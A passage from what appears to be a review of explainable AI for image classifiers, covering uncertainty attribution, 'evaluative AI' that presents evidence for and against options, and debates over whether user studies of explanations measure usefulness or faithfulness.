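where $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstructed value of feature $j$ and $\omega_j$ is the feature's share of the total attribution. Each term is that feature's contribution to the doubt. In one example, a model wrongly predicted lung cancer, and more than half of its uncertainty came from the entry "smoker". An oncologist replied that a yes or no was not enough and that doctors needed to know how much the patient smoked. In a user study with medical experts, these explanations raised confidence in correct predictions and lowered it in incorrect ones, compared with uncertainty scores alone.

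The formula measures how unfamiliar an input is, not how evenly the evidence is divided. If the network reconstructed a duck-rabbit perfectly, the uncertainty would be zero even if the duck and rabbit scores were tied.

Another approach is to stop recommending a label. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts the usual "recommend and defend" systems with "evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against each option and leaves the decision to the user. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes such a tool for images, which shows evidence for and against several skin cancer diagnoses. This approach suits ambiguous images well because the system doesn't have to choose a single label.

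The experimental evidence so far is discouraging. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in people's decisions when they could see evidence for and against each option without a recommendation. But people had to request the evidence, and they made limited use of it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether people seek out both sides than of what they would do if they saw them. It also did not test an image tool.

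### Does an explanation have to be useful?

A serious objection to letting people judge explanations is that they reward what looks right. The FullGrad ratings support this objection, as do the data scientists in Krishna and colleagues' study who chose explanations that matched their intuition. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that in many of the group's studies, simple heatmaps increased people's trust but did not improve, or even reduced, their ability to predict what the network would do.

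The usefulness of an explanation isn't evidence that it is faithful to the network. Nearest neighbours helped people on ImageNet without showing which pixels the network used. People's accuracy with the attention graphs rose from 66% to 86% when they could highlight the relevant parts, although the graphs contained the same information and were no more faithful than before. Defenders of user studies can still fairly argue that an explanation nobody can use has failed at its purpose.

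The objection is strongest against ratings and weakest against prediction tasks, where liking an explanation doesn't improve a person's score. Prediction tasks also suit ambiguous images better than questions about whether the model is right. Müller and colleagues doubt that even faithful maps can help people decide what an ambiguous image shows, because a map shows "where" rather than "what". But researchers could cover different parts of a duck-rabbit and ask people which version the classifier would still call a duck. That question has a right answer even when people disagree about which animal the image shows.
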